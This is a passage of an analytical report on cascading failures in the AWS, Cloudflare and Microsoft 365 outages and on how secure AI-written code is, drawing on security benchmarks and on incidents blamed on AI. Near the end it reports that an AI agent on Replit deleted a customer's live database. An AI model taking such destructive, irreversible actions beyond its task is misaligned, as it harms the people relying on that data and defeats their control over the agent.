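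When DynamoDB returned, the managers tried to renew the leases across the region. There were so many servers that attempts timed out before the managers could complete them, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. This can go on indefinitely. In an invented example, a manager handles 100 requests a minute in order of arrival, and each request expires after ten minutes. If 5,000 arrive together, the first 1,000 succeed. The other 4,000 expire, and new requests for those servers join the back of the queue. The manager then spends 40 minutes on the expired requests, by which time the new ones have expired too, so it keeps working at full speed without completing any more requests.

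AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and its engineers had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 a.m. they began limiting new work and restarting the managers, which emptied the queues. All the servers had leases again by 5:28 a.m.

New virtual computers could now start, but a backlog delayed the network settings they needed, so some went into service before they could communicate. As a result, the health checks in AWS's load balancers, which spread incoming traffic over many machines, gave inconsistent results. The system removed healthy equipment when a check failed, then put it back when the next check passed. These constant changes overloaded the health checks, and the resulting delays triggered an automatic switch away from entire groups of data centres, which took more working equipment out of use. At 9:36 a.m. engineers fixed the connection errors by turning off the automatic switching.

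Some services failed in ways that were hard to predict from the original fault:

- The data-analysis service Redshift replaces a machine when its login credentials expire. During the outage it began replacing machines but could not start new ones, so some customers' databases were unavailable until 4:05 a.m. on 21 October.
- Redshift customers in every AWS region lost one way of logging in for about an hour and a half, because the software looked up their user groups in Virginia.
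- AWS's customer support site moved to another region, as designed. Its designers had prepared for a second system, which supplies account information, to stop responding. That system instead sent invalid responses, and the support site locked out legitimate customers.

The disruption spread through AWS's customers to people who may never have heard of AWS. The messaging app Signal was down for hours, as were some of Amazon's own entertainment services, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025).

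This is an observed failure, and AWS's account is detailed enough to explain each stage, although outsiders can't inspect the code. AWS doesn't attribute any part of the outage to AI. The outage shows that two copies of an automatic program can conflict even when both are installing valid plans, but it isn't evidence that AI makes such conflicts more common. AI agents plausibly could, because an agent may take minutes to decide what to do after reading a setting, and another program could change the setting in that time. This risk is hypothetical, and it would be much lower if the agent read the setting again just before acting.

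### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, speeding up delivery and blocking attacks. Its Bot Management product uses a machine-learning model to score how likely a request is to have come from a program and not a person. Website owners use the scores to decide which bots to let in. The model relies on a file that lists its *features*, the traits of a request that it uses to make the prediction. Cloudflare rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network, because attackers change tactics quickly.

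Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage to a change in the permissions of the database that produced the file. The database stores its tables in one place, called "r0", and gives users access to them through another, called "default". Before the change, a user who listed a table's columns saw only the entries under "default". At 11:05 a.m. UTC, Cloudflare began letting users see the entries under "r0" as well, as part of work to control access more precisely.

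The query that built the feature file asked for a table's columns without specifying "default". This had worked because only the columns under "default" were visible. Once the columns under "r0" became visible too, the query returned both sets, which filled the feature file with duplicates.

The traffic software accepted at most 200 features so that it could reserve memory in advance. The limit seemed generous because the model used only about 60. When a file with more than 200 arrived, a check in the newest version of the software returned an error that the software wasn't written to handle. The software crashed, and visitors saw error pages.

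Cloudflare's figures are not quite consistent. In its summary, Cloudflare says the file doubled, but twice 60 is only 120, well below the limit. Later in the same account, it says the change "more than" doubled the rows and the bad file had more than 200 features. If the file began with 60 entries, it more than tripled. "Doubled" is therefore probably too low, though the mechanism is clear either way.

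The outage resulted from a correct change interacting with at least two latent defects. The permissions change worked as intended and gave users a more accurate list, and the limit had a sensible purpose. But the query depended on an assumption that nobody enforced, and the traffic software could not reject a bad file and keep using the last good one.

#### Why it looked like an attack

Cloudflare was introducing the permissions change gradually across the database. Each time the query ran, it produced a bad file if it reached a part of the database that had the change, and a good file otherwise. The whole network then received that file. When half the database had the change, each new file would have had an even chance of being bad, so the network would have switched between working and failing about every ten minutes on average.

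Engineers don't expect an internal error to disappear and return like this, but an attacker can start and stop sending traffic at will. Cloudflare's staff also knew of a recent series of very large attacks that flooded targets with traffic, and they wondered if this was another. Then Cloudflare's status page went down too, which turned out to be a coincidence. The page ran on another company's systems and did not depend on Cloudflare, so some engineers suspected that someone was attacking both.

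Cloudflare applied the permissions change to its database in stages, but it sent the resulting files everywhere at once, so the gradual rollout did not limit the damage. The gradual rollout also made the fault harder to diagnose, because the failure was intermittent until the whole database had the change and every file was bad.

Staff began investigating at 11:32 a.m. They first saw symptoms in Workers KV, a storage service that depends on the traffic software, and tried to restore it by limiting its traffic. By 1:37 p.m., about two hours into the investigation, they were confident that the feature file was responsible, and by 2:30 they had installed a good one across the network.

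ThousandEyes (2025), a company that monitors internet services, detected the problem from about 11:30 and found that Cloudflare's servers were reachable but returned processing errors. These outside measurements are consistent with the account that software crashed, but they could not have revealed the database change.

#### Side effects

Cloudflare was moving customers from an older version of its traffic software to a newer one. The bad file crashed the newer version, but the older version kept running and gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots turned away large numbers of real visitors. This failure was less severe but could be harder to notice, because the scores were in the usual form and the websites' own rules acted on them.

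The outage also strained Cloudflare's debugging tools, which automatically collect extra information about unexpected errors. There were so many errors that this work used up much of the servers' processing power and slowed traffic. Most customers could not log in to Cloudflare's control panel because the login page used another Cloudflare product that had failed. After the repair, so many people tried to log in at once that the control panel became unreliable again from 2:40 to 3:30 p.m. All services were back to normal at 5:06 p.m.

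AI was one component in this observed failure, but the model did not make a bad decision. The newer software crashed while loading the model's list of features, before the model could score a request. Conventional software reading a list of banned addresses could have failed the same way if it had a similar limit. The need to update the model quickly helped the bad file spread, but a list of banned addresses might need frequent updates too. The case is better evidence about the software and data around an AI model than about the reliability of learned behaviour.

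### Microsoft 365, 12–13 November 2026

On 12 November 2026, the day before the FAA's ground stop, most users of Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, lost access to their mailboxes. The disruption lasted from 4:20 p.m. UTC until 4:10 p.m. the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026). Downdetector, a website that tracks outages, received over 7.7 million problem reports in 60 hours. *Microsoft Outage Exposes Concentration Risks in Digital Infrastructure* (Kehoe, 2026) describes the outage as the largest on the site since Amazon's. In Britain, some hospitals cancelled operations and staff used paper records, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026).

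The failure was in gateway servers, which receive requests from the internet and pass them to the right service. In its final report of 20 November, Microsoft (2026) attributes the failure to a latent defect in a Windows configuration that only these gateways used. Three conditions together exposed it: some gateway capacity was out of service, traffic from the Teams meeting and chat service had moved to the gateways that Exchange Online used, and North American traffic was at its daily peak. Microsoft considers this combination within the normal operating range, so without the defect it should not have disrupted service.

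#### A defect that got worse on better machines

The defect came from a fix that Microsoft began installing on the gateways in July. The fix led to *lock contention* inside a Windows process that handles incoming connections. A lock lets only one task at a time use a shared resource. Contention occurs when many tasks queue for the same resource and stall, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*.

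Microsoft tested the change under load, but mostly on older servers with fewer processor cores (the units that carry out instructions). The problem was worse on newer servers with more cores. Extra cores make a server more powerful, but they don't help with work that only one task can do at a time.

Suppose each request needs 1 millisecond of work while holding the lock and 19 milliseconds of other work. The lock allows at most 1,000 requests a second on any server. A server with 16 cores runs out of processing power at 800 requests a second, before it reaches that limit. A server with 64 cores could handle 3,200, so it reaches the lock's limit first, and further requests pile up. Testers who pushed the smaller server to its maximum would see no sign of the lock. The real defect did more damage than a cap on requests would, because contention for the lock used up processing power and memory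 until the server stopped responding.

The tests also used different traffic from the working gateways. Microsoft then rolled out the fix in stages over several weeks and saw no problems, and the fix ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. As with Knight Capital's new trading code, the staged rollout could reveal a fault only if the conditions that trigger it occurred during the rollout.

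#### How the conditions came together

Microsoft has two separate gateway systems of different designs, so that many of its services can switch to the other if one fails. Early on 12 November, a routing problem in the eastern United States caused Teams requests to time out. At 1:07 a.m. UTC, an automatic system moved Teams traffic to the gateway that also served Exchange Online, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*. This protected Teams from the routing problem, but both services now depended on the same gateway. Problems began 15 hours later, as North American traffic approached its peak.

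Nearly 14 percent of that gateway's capacity was out of service at the time, and Microsoft has given two explanations. Business Standard's *Over 80% of servers were down at peak of global outage* reports that, in a summary of the preliminary findings on 16 November, Microsoft executive vice-president Charles Lamanna blamed an unrelated issue from the previous day. The final report refers to planned maintenance. IBTimes UK adds that Microsoft had taken the servers out of service to install the latest version of its software.

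The difference matters because Microsoft might have been able to postpone maintenance once Teams traffic moved, but not a fault that had already happened. Both descriptions may be partly true. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) quotes Lamanna as saying the missing capacity was due to return through "routine maintenance and health processes", so the earlier issue may have led to the maintenance. Where the two reports conflict, the final one is the better source because it replaced the preliminary one and Microsoft had more time to check it. In both accounts, the missing capacity would have been harmless by itself.

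#### The arithmetic of a cascade

If a fraction f of identical servers stops and the total load stays the same, each remaining server carries 1 ÷ (1 − f) times its previous load. If 14 percent stop, each remaining server carries about 16 percent more (1 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 1.16). If half stop, each carries twice as much, and if 80 percent stop, five times as much.

This could combine with the other conditions. Suppose a gateway has 100 servers, and the defect makes a server stop responding above 90 requests a second when it could otherwise handle 120. Teams adds 15 percent to the total load.

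| Conditions | Working servers | Total requests per second | Requests per server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet hours, Teams traffic added, 14 servers out | 86 | 5,750 | 67 |
| Peak hours, no Teams traffic, all servers working | 100 | 7,000 | 70 |
| Peak hours, Teams traffic added, all servers working | 100 | 8,050 | 81 |
| Peak hours, no Teams traffic, 14 servers out | 86 | 7,000 | 81 |
| Peak hours, Teams traffic added, 14 servers out | 86 | 8,050 | 94 |

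Only the last combination exceeds the defect's limit of 90, and a server without the defect could still handle it. Testing each change separately would reveal no problem.

Once servers begin to fail, automatic rerouting makes the problem worse by increasing the load on the rest. If ten of the 86 stop, the other 76 receive 106 requests a second each. If only 50 remain, each receives 161. When fewer than 68 are left, each receives more than 120, which would overload even a server without the defect, so overload alone can continue the cascade that the defect started.

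Microsoft's gateways followed the same pattern. Lamanna explained that rerouting happens often and normally keeps a service running when a server fails. It works when the remaining servers are healthy and have room for more traffic. Here they all had the same defect, and each failure pushed the others closer to failing. In less than two hours, more than 80 percent of the servers stopped responding. Lamanna's post gives that figure for the whole fleet, but El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) applies it to North America.

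Users' reports provide a rough independent check on the timing. In Kehoe's data, US reports peaked at 1:25 p.m. Eastern time, about two hours after the outage began. This fits Microsoft's description of a failure that built up over nearly two hours.

The invented gateway could have avoided the cascade by refusing about 4 percent of its traffic. At 90 requests a second each, 86 servers can handle 7,740 of the 8,050 requests, so turning away the other 310 would have kept every server within its limit. Load shedding on a power grid works on the same principle. This assumes that the gateway could identify the limit in time, which is difficult when nobody knows the defect exists.

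#### Why the failure was not contained

Microsoft divides the gateway into regions and thousands of smaller capacity units, which should keep a failure in one from reaching the others, but this isolation did not work. Lamanna blamed "a separate issue", according to iTnews, but did not say what it was, so it is hard to judge whether the isolation had a latent defect or rerouting carried the load across its boundaries. Microsoft plans to limit future Teams switches to the affected region, according to IT之家's *微软公布 Outlook 全球宕机最终报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the final findings. This suggests that the switch on 12 November moved traffic well beyond the area with the routing problem.

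The outage probably became global because isolation between regions failed. North America's peak falls at night in much of Asia, when local traffic should be low. If each region had handled only its own load, the conditions that exposed the defect would have been much less likely to occur in all of them at once.

#### Why recovery took almost a day

Microsoft misunderstood the problem at first. Its early updates blamed "elevated load" in several regions, but hours later it announced that total traffic had not risen, according to Outlook India's *Microsoft Fixes Global Outage After Over 24 Hours*. The load on each working server had risen because so many others had stopped. Microsoft realised this at 7:20 p.m. UTC, three hours after the outage began, according to El Cronista. Engineers also struggled to coordinate. They exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 Teams chats, and one executive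 compared the response to a "fog of war" in an internal memo that IBTimes UK describes.

The age of the defect caused another delay. Microsoft's tools can quickly reverse only recent changes, and this one was several months old, so engineers had to write an update that returned the code to its earlier state. They then took each server out of service, restarted it, installed the update, restarted it again and returned it to use. By 7:20 a.m. on 13 November, 15 hours after the outage began, the update was on only part of the gateway's capacity.

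Restarting servers without the update often failed because waiting traffic overwhelmed them as soon as they returned. In the invented gateway, with the defect still present and 8,050 requests arriving each second, at least 90 of the 100 servers would have to return together, or they would exceed their limits and fail again. The update raises each server's limit to 120, but at least 68 would still have to return together. Microsoft applied its update to large blocks of servers, sometimes more than half a region at a time, and also restricted some types of traffic.

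The real gateways had to handle a backlog as well as normal traffic, because mail servers at other companies kept trying to deliver messages that Exchange Online had not accepted. Kehoe found that reports of problems with Gmail, Google's email service, rose to more than 40 times their usual level, probably because messages to Outlook users bounced and the senders wrongly blamed Gmail.

Microsoft extended the period for retrying delivery from 24 to 48 hours and found no permanently lost business email. IT之家 reports that some delayed messages to personal mailboxes that had been inactive for more than 30 days could not be delivered, and that the senders received failure notices. Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* (2026) therefore overstates the outcome when it says that the outage lost no email.

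#### What Microsoft ruled out

IBTimes Australia quotes a statement Microsoft made during the outage, which described the cause as "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI". El Cronista and IBTimes UK report that the company's later account also ruled out a cyberattack and AI tools. These statements all come from Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools and so has an interest in ruling out AI. They are still credible, because lock contention is a familiar programming problem and the rest of the sequence can be explained without AI.

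The outage is an observed case of an interaction turning a latent defect into a cascade of failures. By Microsoft's account, the company's AI tools played no part in the fault, so the outage can't be used as an example of AI-written code causing a breakdown or as evidence that such code is safe.

The outage disrupted AI products. Microsoft's Copilot assistant lost some features that use Exchange Online, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make the ChatGPT and Claude assistants, both recorded errors in the connectors that link their products to Microsoft 365. A company that used assistants from all three suppliers would still have relied on a single source of data for work involving its Microsoft email.

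## Flaws in AI-written code and the failures linked to it

Microsoft ruled out AI tools as a cause of its outage, but AI now writes a large share of new software. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites Google as reporting that coding agents generate 75 percent of its new code. A TechRadar opinion column, *Your cloud vendors are shipping AI-generated code. More outages are coming*, gives a Google figure of more than 25 percent for "AI-assisted" code. Both figures come from Google, which sells AI coding tools, and they may not measure the same thing. "Assisted" could include a single line that a programmer accepted from an autocomplete tool, while an agent can write a whole change by itself.

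Sun and colleagues also cite a 2026 survey of over 15,000 professional developers, 68 percent of whom used coding agents every day at work. They add that developers review the agents' changes less and less. If so, more of the flaws in AI-written code will reach working systems and stay there as latent defects.

### How working code can be insecure

Home Assistant, a program that controls the devices in a home, keeps an error log that people can fetch over the network. The log can contain sensitive information. Compagna (2026), in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, describes a flaw in an old version of this feature. The program checked that visitors had logged in before it answered most requests, but it did not check requests for "static" files, a category meant for fixed content such as images. A programmer had published the log as a static file, so visitors could fetch it without logging in.

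| Who asks for the log | What should happen | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A logged-in user | The program sends it | The program sent it |
| A stranger on the network | The program refuses | The program sent it |

The feature passes a test of whether users can read the log, but that test covers only the first row. The second row describes something the program must not do, which a request such as "let users see the error log" leaves out. Serving images without a login and offering the log for download are each reasonable, but the combination created the flaw, as with the door lock that trusts the lamp.

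Some flaws change how long a program takes to answer but not the answer itself, so ordinary tests, which compare only answers, miss them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, had an agent write the function that checks passwords in Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. The agent's function correctly refused logins to accounts with no usable password, but it did so immediately, while a login with a username that didn't exist took measurably longer. An attacker could use the difference to find out which usernames are real. The secure version performs a fake password check in both cases, so that every refusal takes about the same time.

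### Security tests from 2021 to 2026

Early research concerned GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as a programmer typed. Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, wrote 89 unfinished programs that could easily be completed in a way that introduced a well-known type of weakness. Copilot offered up to 25 completions for each, which gave 1,689 programs. The researchers examined these with a code scanner and by hand, and found about 40 percent vulnerable. They did not check whether the programs worked or whether an attacker could exploit the weaknesses.

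*BAXBENCH* (2025) tests models on complete web applications instead of code fragments. Its 392 tasks cover 28 applications, each in 14 programming frameworks, and it scores each result by attacking the running application. The best of 11 models produced a correct and secure application in 35 percent of tasks.

Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, SusVibes, tests agents on 186 tasks from large open-source Python projects. Each task is based on a feature that a programmer once added with a vulnerability, which somebody later fixed. The researchers removed the feature and asked an agent to write it again from a description that left out security. They then ran hidden tests for whether the feature worked and whether it had the old vulnerability. An agent using Claude 4 Sonnet wrote working code for 57 percent of the tasks but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8 percent, so about four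 in five of its working solutions contained the flaw. The most secure of the 12 combinations of model and agent software reached 12.9 percent.

A newer benchmark suggests that this gap has persisted through several generations of models. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, built 450 tasks in seven programming languages from 150 real vulnerabilities. For each vulnerability, the agent has to fill in missing functions in one task, write missing files in another and rebuild a larger part of the project in the third. The six agents tested wrote working code for 73.6 to 91.3 percent of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 did best on security, with 25.1 percent of its solutions both working and secure, and the others scored 16.4 to 24.7 percent.

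These percentages do not estimate how much ordinary AI-written code is insecure. Wu and colleagues ranked public vulnerabilities by the size of the fix and of the project, then chose the hardest in each language. They also counted a solution as insecure if it failed a single security test. Ong and Vikati (2026) scored each test separately and got much higher numbers. They asked two commercial agents to build the same web application and ran 33 attacks against it. The applications built with the FastAPI framework withstood 92 to 96 percent of the attacks. Even at 96 percent, one of the 33 attacks succeeded, so that application would have counted as insecure under Wu and colleagues' rule.

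Applications built with another framework, Next.js, withstood only 73 to 75 percent. Ong and Vikati attribute about half of the difference to protections that FastAPI provides automatically. A company may therefore gain as much from choosing a framework with safe defaults as from choosing a better agent, but a comparison of two agents on one application can't establish this.

#### Do newer models do better?

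The best evidence of progress comes from repeated runs of the SusVibes benchmark, on which the security company Endor Labs tests commercial agents. By June 2026, the top security score on its leaderboard, the *Agent Security League*, was 24 percent, achieved by the coding tool Cursor with GPT-5.5. In September, Compagna reported 37.4 percent for Claude Code with Fable 5.1, about three times the best result in the original SusVibes study.

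Part of that increase may come from different rules, because Endor Labs leaves out tasks whose tests require details nobody is likely to guess. The software around a model also affects the results. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, in an agent called OpenCode, wrote working code for 93 percent of the SusVibes tasks and secure code for 28 percent. Endor Labs' figures for the same model in OpenAI's Codex are 63 and 22 percent.

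Models may also have seen the SusVibes vulnerabilities and their fixes in training, because both are public. Endor Labs looks for signs that an agent recalled a fix and removes those solutions from the score. Claude Opus 5 led Fable 5.1 by 46.4 to 41.3 percent before this correction and trailed it by 32.4 to 37.4 percent afterwards. An AI model makes the final decision in each suspicious case, so the corrected scores contain some error too. The correction is still necessary because recalling an old fix doesn't help an agent write a feature that nobody has written before.

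Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) is less encouraging. Across all the models the security company tested, about 44 percent of coding tasks produced a known vulnerability, nearly the same as when it began the series. The two companies' results can both be right, because Veracode averages over every model, while the top of a leaderboard shows only the best. Both companies also sell products that find insecure code, so they have some incentive to report bad results.

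#### The missing human baseline

These scores don't measure whether agents write less secure code than people do. Every SusVibes task comes from a feature that a programmer first wrote insecurely, so the original programmers would score zero. An agent that scores 37 percent beats them only because the selection excluded every feature they wrote securely. A fair comparison would choose features without considering whether the human version was secure, then give programmers and agents the same description.

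In a 2023 experiment at Stanford University, people who used an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure, according to Jackson (2024) in *AI-Generated Code is Causing Outages and Security Issues in Businesses*. Assistants then were much weaker than current agents, so the result about the code may be out of date. The misplaced confidence could last longer, because it depends on the users as well as the model.

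### Which flaws agents miss

Wu and colleagues' results differ greatly by type of weakness. The table shows the share of solutions, across all six agents, that both worked and were secure.

| What the secure code must do | Working and secure |
|---|---|
| Stay within the memory set aside for it | 34.3% |
| Keep file operations inside the permitted folders | 24.3% |
| Check who is allowed to do what | 18.3% |
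| Refuse to contact forbidden network addresses | 2.4% |
| Withhold private information | 0.7% |

A programmer can often tell that a memory check is needed by looking at the lines that use the memory. But deciding whether to withhold information requires knowing who will use the program, what the information is and what else can access it. Those facts may be in another part of the system, or known only to the owner. Agents therefore did worst where security depended most on how their code would interact with its surroundings.

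Of all the combinations on Endor Labs' leaderboard, only Fable 5.1 wrote a secure solution to the Home Assistant task. Before writing anything, it read the code that served static files and found that this route skipped the login check. The information needed for a secure solution was in a different part of the program from the new feature.

Extra testing by the agent doesn't necessarily help. In one of Wu and colleagues' tasks, Kimi K3 wrote a service that imports data from uploaded files. It also wrote 33 checks, found a bug in the handling of damaged files and fixed it. The service then passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it used a file reader that creates whatever kinds of objects an uploaded file specifies. Two other agents used a restricted version of the same reader and passed all the tests. Kimi K3's checks could not reveal the problem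 because it had written them for files from honest users.

Asking for secure code helps more. Wu and colleagues repeated the tasks with four of the agents, adding one sentence that asked for code free of plausible vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 24.7 to 46.2 percent, and two other agents improved by about 16 points, with almost no loss of working code. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only one point. Agents can evidently avoid many flaws that they leave in when the prompt doesn't mention security. But even with the added sentence, more than half of each agent's solutions failed, and they still rarely withheld private information.

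Zhao and colleagues had less success with a more specific hint. When they told an agent which type of weakness to avoid, its security score rose only from 11.8 to 15.1 percent, and slightly fewer of its solutions worked. That agent used an older model and had already received a general reminder, so there was less room for improvement.

Agents cannot be relied on to repair flaws later. In *SecProbe* (2026), which tests repairs on 353 tasks, the best agent passed every check in only 28 percent of runs. Many of the other runs produced partial repairs, which could lead an owner to believe a flaw had been fixed.

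#### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A company could ask a second model to review the first one's code, but this works best if the two have different weaknesses. In Wu and colleagues' study, the best of six agents secured 25.1 percent of the tasks, while 44 percent were secured by at least one agent, so using several models would help. If the agents had succeeded and failed independently, however, about 76 percent of the tasks would have been secured by at least one, because multiplying the six failure rates gives a 24 percent chance that all of them fail. The lower actual figure suggests that the agents tended to fail on the same tasks.

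The shortfall shows that different companies' models tend to fail on the same tasks. This may be because they learned from much of the same public code, or because some tasks are hard for all of them. Either way, an organisation that uses six suppliers has less protection than it would if their models failed independently.

### Copying flaws from existing code

An agent that joins an existing project reads the code around its task and imitates it. Sun and colleagues tested what happens when that code is insecure. They took 20 places in real C and C++ projects that had once contained a memory flaw, removed the relevant code and asked agents to write it again. Each project contained similar code elsewhere. The agents received the same task in two versions of the project, and only one version had the necessary safety check in that similar code.

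All five agents wrote secure code less often when similar code nearby was insecure, by an average of 35 percentage points. Success meant that the project compiled and an input known to trigger the old flaw no longer did so. With five attempts at each task, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 91 of 100 when the similar code was secure and 42 of 100 when it was insecure.

The effect was much smaller when agents did not need the existing code. In a second experiment, agents wrote web applications in a folder next to unrelated ones. Compared with an empty folder, insecure applications nearby lowered the share of results that were both working and secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. Agents copied more, both good and bad, when told to follow the project's existing style. Warning them against copying bugs reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

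When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own insecure C and C++ code, the agents identified the flaw in 70 percent of cases. When asked to explain why they had written it that way, they pointed to similar code elsewhere in the project in 76 percent of cases. A separate review step should therefore catch many copied flaws, even if the same model does the review.

Sun and colleagues warn that projects could become steadily less secure as agents add code, because each flaw can serve as a template for more. Their figures for GPT-5.6 Sol allow a rough estimate of the strength of this feedback loop. If x is the insecure share of the similar code in a project, assume that the agent's failure rate rises linearly from 9 percent when x is zero to 58 percent when x is one, and that every failure counts as insecure. The insecure share of new code would then be 0.09 + 0.49x.

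If each batch of new code becomes the example for the next, the insecure share settles at about 18 percent, whether the original code was all secure or all insecure. It rises from 9 percent in the first case and falls from 58 percent to 37 and then 27 in the second. The limit is the solution of x = 0.09 + 0.49x, where x is the insecure share. In this example, copying roughly doubles the long-run rate of flaws but doesn't make it grow without limit the way the two booksellers' prices did. The number of flaws would still increase as the project grew.

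The 18 percent figure is not a forecast, because it assumes a straight line and the researchers chose tasks where copying could do harm. They also didn't test human programmers on the same tasks. People copy code too and may spread flaws the same way, but an agent can do it faster and across many more projects.

### Invented package names

Most programs also depend on *packages*, ready-made pieces of software that people publish in public registries. A language model can write a plausible name for a package that doesn't exist. Normally the installation fails, and the agent or its user notices the mistake. But if a stranger has published something under that name, the installation succeeds and brings the stranger's code into the program.

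The registry lets anyone claim an unused name, and the installer fetches whatever package the program requests. Both work as designed, but when the program requests a package whose name the model invented, an attacker can claim that name and supply the package.

The danger of invented package names depends on how often a model repeats the same one. In a hypothetical example, a model writes 100,000 programs and invents a package name in 1,000 of them. A stranger who registers one of those names can affect only one program if every name is different, but 500 if half the mistakes use that name. A widely used model is a shared dependency because the same mistake can appear in the work of developers who have never met. A company can reduce the risk by allowing agents to install packages only from an approved list.

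### Maintaining code over many months

An agent can write code that passes every test today but will be difficult to change later. For example, it might copy an online shop's tax calculation into each of ten pages. The shop works until the tax rate changes and someone updates only nine of the copies.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-CI*, designed a benchmark to measure this kind of problem. Its 100 tasks come from real projects and cover an average of 233 days and 71 recorded changes. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026), which uses a later release with 226 tasks, explains the procedure:

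1. The agents start with an old version of a project, and the benchmark runs tests from a later version.
2. An "architect" agent studies the failures and writes a list of requirements.
3. A "programmer" agent changes the code to meet them.
4. The benchmark runs the tests again, and the cycle continues until they all pass or the agents run out of rounds.

Because the agents keep working on their own earlier code, a poor decision can cause trouble several rounds later. Small risks also accumulate. An agent with a 2 percent chance of breaking an existing feature in each round has only a 55 percent chance of completing 30 rounds without breaking one.

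The AI critic Gary Marcus quotes a social-media summary by Chris Laub, who wrote that 18 agents "failed spectacularly" on the benchmark. This verdict is second-hand and comes without scores, and Marcus adds that some of the latest systems have done better than earlier ones. The human baseline is also a problem, but in the opposite direction from SusVibes. The tests come from a version that the project's developers wrote, so the developers presumably pass by definition. They were also free to decide what the later version should do, while the agents have to match it.

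The benchmark tests whether the software keeps working but not whether it stays secure, so an agent could pass every round while leaving the error log open to strangers.

### Evidence from software in use

*Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (2023), by Fu and colleagues, examined Copilot's code in projects published on the code-sharing site GitHub, rather than in benchmark tasks chosen by researchers. It found security issues in 24.5 percent of the JavaScript samples, according to the survey *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025). This is better evidence about the code programmers accepted from Copilot than the 40 percent from Pearce and colleagues, who included suggestions that a programmer might have rejected. But Copilot has changed a great deal since the study, which also doesn't show how many issues the programmers would have created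 without Copilot.

GitClear, a company that analyses code, looked for signs of lower quality in 153 million changed lines written between 2020 and 2023. Jackson reports that it found a rise in the share of code that programmers corrected or removed within two weeks of writing it. GitClear projected that by 2024 this share would be double its 2021 level. The rise coincided with the spread of AI assistants, but that doesn't prove they caused it. A quick correction may also mean somebody caught a mistake before it did any harm.

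Tracing known vulnerabilities to the changes that introduced them would be more direct, but interpreting the result requires comparing AI's share of the flaws with its share of the code. If AI writes 75 percent of a company's code and accounts for 75 percent of its flaws, AI and people introduce flaws at the same rate. If AI accounts for 90 percent of the flaws, its rate is three times the human rate, because the ratio of AI to human flaws (90 to 10, or 9) is three times the ratio of AI to human code (75 to 25, or 3).

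Two things can distort such a count. A programmer may paste in AI-written code without labelling it, so AI appears to write less code than it does. Human-written code is also older on average, so people have had more time to find its flaws. A fair study would compare code of the same age that does similar work.

### Outages blamed on AI

By September 2024, Tariq Shaukat, the chief executive of Sonar, was hearing about more and more companies with outages linked to AI-written code, he told Jackson. Sonar had heard of repeated outages at major financial institutions, where the developers blamed AI. Shaukat thought the usual cause was insufficient review, partly because developers felt less responsible for code they hadn't written. These reports come from a company that sells tools for checking code, and outsiders can't verify them because the article doesn't name the institutions.

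The TechRadar column makes the broader claim that AI-written code is making cloud outages more frequent and severe. Its author, who works for APIContext, a company that sells monitoring services, gives the Amazon and Cloudflare outages of late 2025 as examples. Neither company attributed its outage to AI-written code, which the author acknowledges for Cloudflare. The column's reliability figures don't establish the connection either, because the share of cloud services available 99.99 percent of the time fell from 18 percent in 2022 to 7 percent in 2023, before coding agents were in wide use.

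An investigation into an "AI-related" outage has to separate three possible causes, because each has a different remedy:

| Cause | Invented example | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| A fault in AI-written code | An agent writes a billing program that fails on 29 February | Testing and review before release |
| A harmful action by an agent | An agent that someone asked to free up storage deletes the billing records | A person's approval before any deletion |
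| Excessive permissions | An agent that someone asked to change a website's colours is also able to delete the billing records | Access only to what the task requires |

Excessive permissions resemble a latent defect that an agent, a careless employee or an attacker could trigger. Reviewing the agent's code more closely would not prevent failures triggered by the employee or attacker, because these can occur even if the code has no flaws.

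In July 2025, an AI agent on the programming platform Replit deleted a customer's live database. The agent's own action caused the harm, so the incident is not evidence about the quality of the code it wrote. The deletion resulted from both a bad decision by the agent and people's decision to let it change the live database. An agent with access only to a copy might have made the same mistake without destroying anything important.

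Amazon's case is harder to classify. In March 2026, the Financial Times published a report headlined "Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages". Marcus presented it as confirming his earlier warnings that AI-written code would be hard to maintain. The headline doesn't support that conclusion, because "AI-related" could describe any of the three causes, or an outage caused by an engineer following bad advice from an AI assistant. To attribute an outage to AI-written code, investigators would need to identify the faulty lines, establish that a model wrote them, and show that the outage would not have happened without them.

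## The PHP flaws of October 2026

AI models can also find flaws in code that long predates coding agents. In August 2026, researchers used such models to build attacks on two old flaws in PHP, a programming language that web servers use to assemble pages as visitors request them. When a shopper opens an online basket, for example, a PHP program may look up the items and add up the prices. WordPress, Drupal and Joomla, all popular programs for managing websites, run on PHP.

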